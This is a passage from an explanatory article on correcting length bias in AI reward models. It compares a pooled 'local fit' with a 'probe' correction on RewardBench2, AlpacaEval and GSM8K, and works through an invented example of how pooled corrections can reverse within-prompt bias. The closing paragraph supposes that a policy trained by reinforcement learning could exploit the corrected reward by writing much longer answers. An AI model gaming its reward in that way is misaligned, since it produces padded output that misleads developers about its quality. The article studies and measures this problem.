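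Fein and colleagues had expected a small rise, because the probe removes a penalty from these models and a bonus from DeBERTa. The correlation moved towards zero in only one of the five cases, but that doesn't by itself show that the correction failed in the other four. The benchmark's longer answers may also be better, or may belong to prompts where all the answers score well, and in either case even an unbiased reward model would have a positive correlation.

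The length probe lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call the result non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the difference between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The Ai2 model lost 1.9 points, and its average margin between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 2.81 to 2.49. As with reward scaling, smaller margins act like a stronger KL penalty, which could explain part of any change in a policy trained on the corrected scores.

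### Re-testing the corrections on best-of-n

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues published a re-test of the local fit and the probe, using best-of-n with five reward models, four of them state of the art. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the local fit cut the mean absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. A large drop was almost inevitable, because the local fit subtracts the trend that the pooled correlation measures.

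But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts on AlpacaEval, the correction left all four leading reward models with a negative correlation between length and reward, meaning they favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, it left all five models with a positive correlation, meaning they favoured longer answers, and for the four leading models the correlation was further from zero than before.

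In an invented example of this, a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts. Within each prompt, the shortest and longest answers get the same score, so the within-prompt correlation is zero.

| Prompt | Length in words | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1.4 |
| | 200 | 3 | 1.8 |
| | 300 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 300 | 4 | 2.2 |
| | 400 | 5 | 2.6 |
| | 500 | 4 | 1.0 |

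Prompt B has longer answers and higher scores, so the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.70. A straight line fitted to all six answers rises by 0.6 points per 100 words, and the last column subtracts 0.6 points per 100 words from each score. The pooled correlation is now exactly zero, but the correlation within each prompt has gone from 0 to −0.72. In both prompts, the longest answer used to tie with the shortest and now scores 1.2 points below it.

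In general, the slope of a pooled line is a weighted average,

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{S_B\, b_B + S_W\, b_W}{S_B + S_W},$$

where $b_B$ is the slope between prompts, $b_W$ is the slope within them, and the weights $S_B$ and $S_W$ measure how much length varies between and within prompts. After the subtraction, the slope within prompts is $b_W - b_{\text{pooled}}$. It is zero only if score and length are related in the same way between prompts as within them. The local fit bends the line but mixes the two slopes in the same way.

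Recent reward models seem to be a case where this goes wrong. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the mean absolute correlation within prompts was only 0.10 before any correction. Singhal and colleagues had measured 0.55 to 0.72 in their reward models of 2023. The comparison is rough, because the answers came from different policies and 64 answers of about the same length can't show much correlation. Still, a pooled correlation of 0.316 against 0.10 within prompts suggests that most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts. A correction large enough to remove it would be too large within each prompt.

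The same account would explain the reversal on GSM8K if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The pooled line would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would add a bonus for longer responses to the same problem.

The effect on the quality of the selected answers was mixed. Compared with no correction, the local fit lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers dropped by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model. After allowing for sampling noise, Lamparth and colleagues count two results across the two sets of prompts as real losses, although both would count as successes by the pooled correlation alone.

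The probe did better. In best-of-64 tests by Fein and colleagues, it lowered the mean absolute within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Building the probe by comparing padded and concise solutions to the same problems probably helps, because differences between problems cancel out.

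For AlpacaEval, however, Fein and colleagues built new probes from 293 prompts of the same kind as the 512 they tested on, because the best probe depends on the data used to build it. The maths probe might have done worse on AlpacaEval. To use the method on open-ended questions, a developer would need suitable examples for each kind of prompt, and it is harder to be sure that a padded answer to such a question is no better than a concise one.

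These comparisons are not independent either. Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both 2026 papers, so the people who reported the local fit's failures also designed the probe that outperformed it. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind their criticism of pooled corrections, but it would be worth having another group measure the size of the probe's advantage.

A pooled correction is also fairly easy to repair when each prompt has several answers, as in best-of-n and GRPO. Subtracting each prompt's average score and length from its answers' scores and lengths before fitting the curve removes the differences between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centred correction of this kind for the linear case. In the example above, the centred line would be flat, so the correction would leave the scores unchanged.

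Best-of-n is a mild test for any of these methods, because it only chooses among answers that the original policy writes. Neither of the 2026 papers reports reinforcement learning on probe-corrected rewards. Under PPO or GRPO, a policy could learn to write answers much longer than any the developers used to build the probe.
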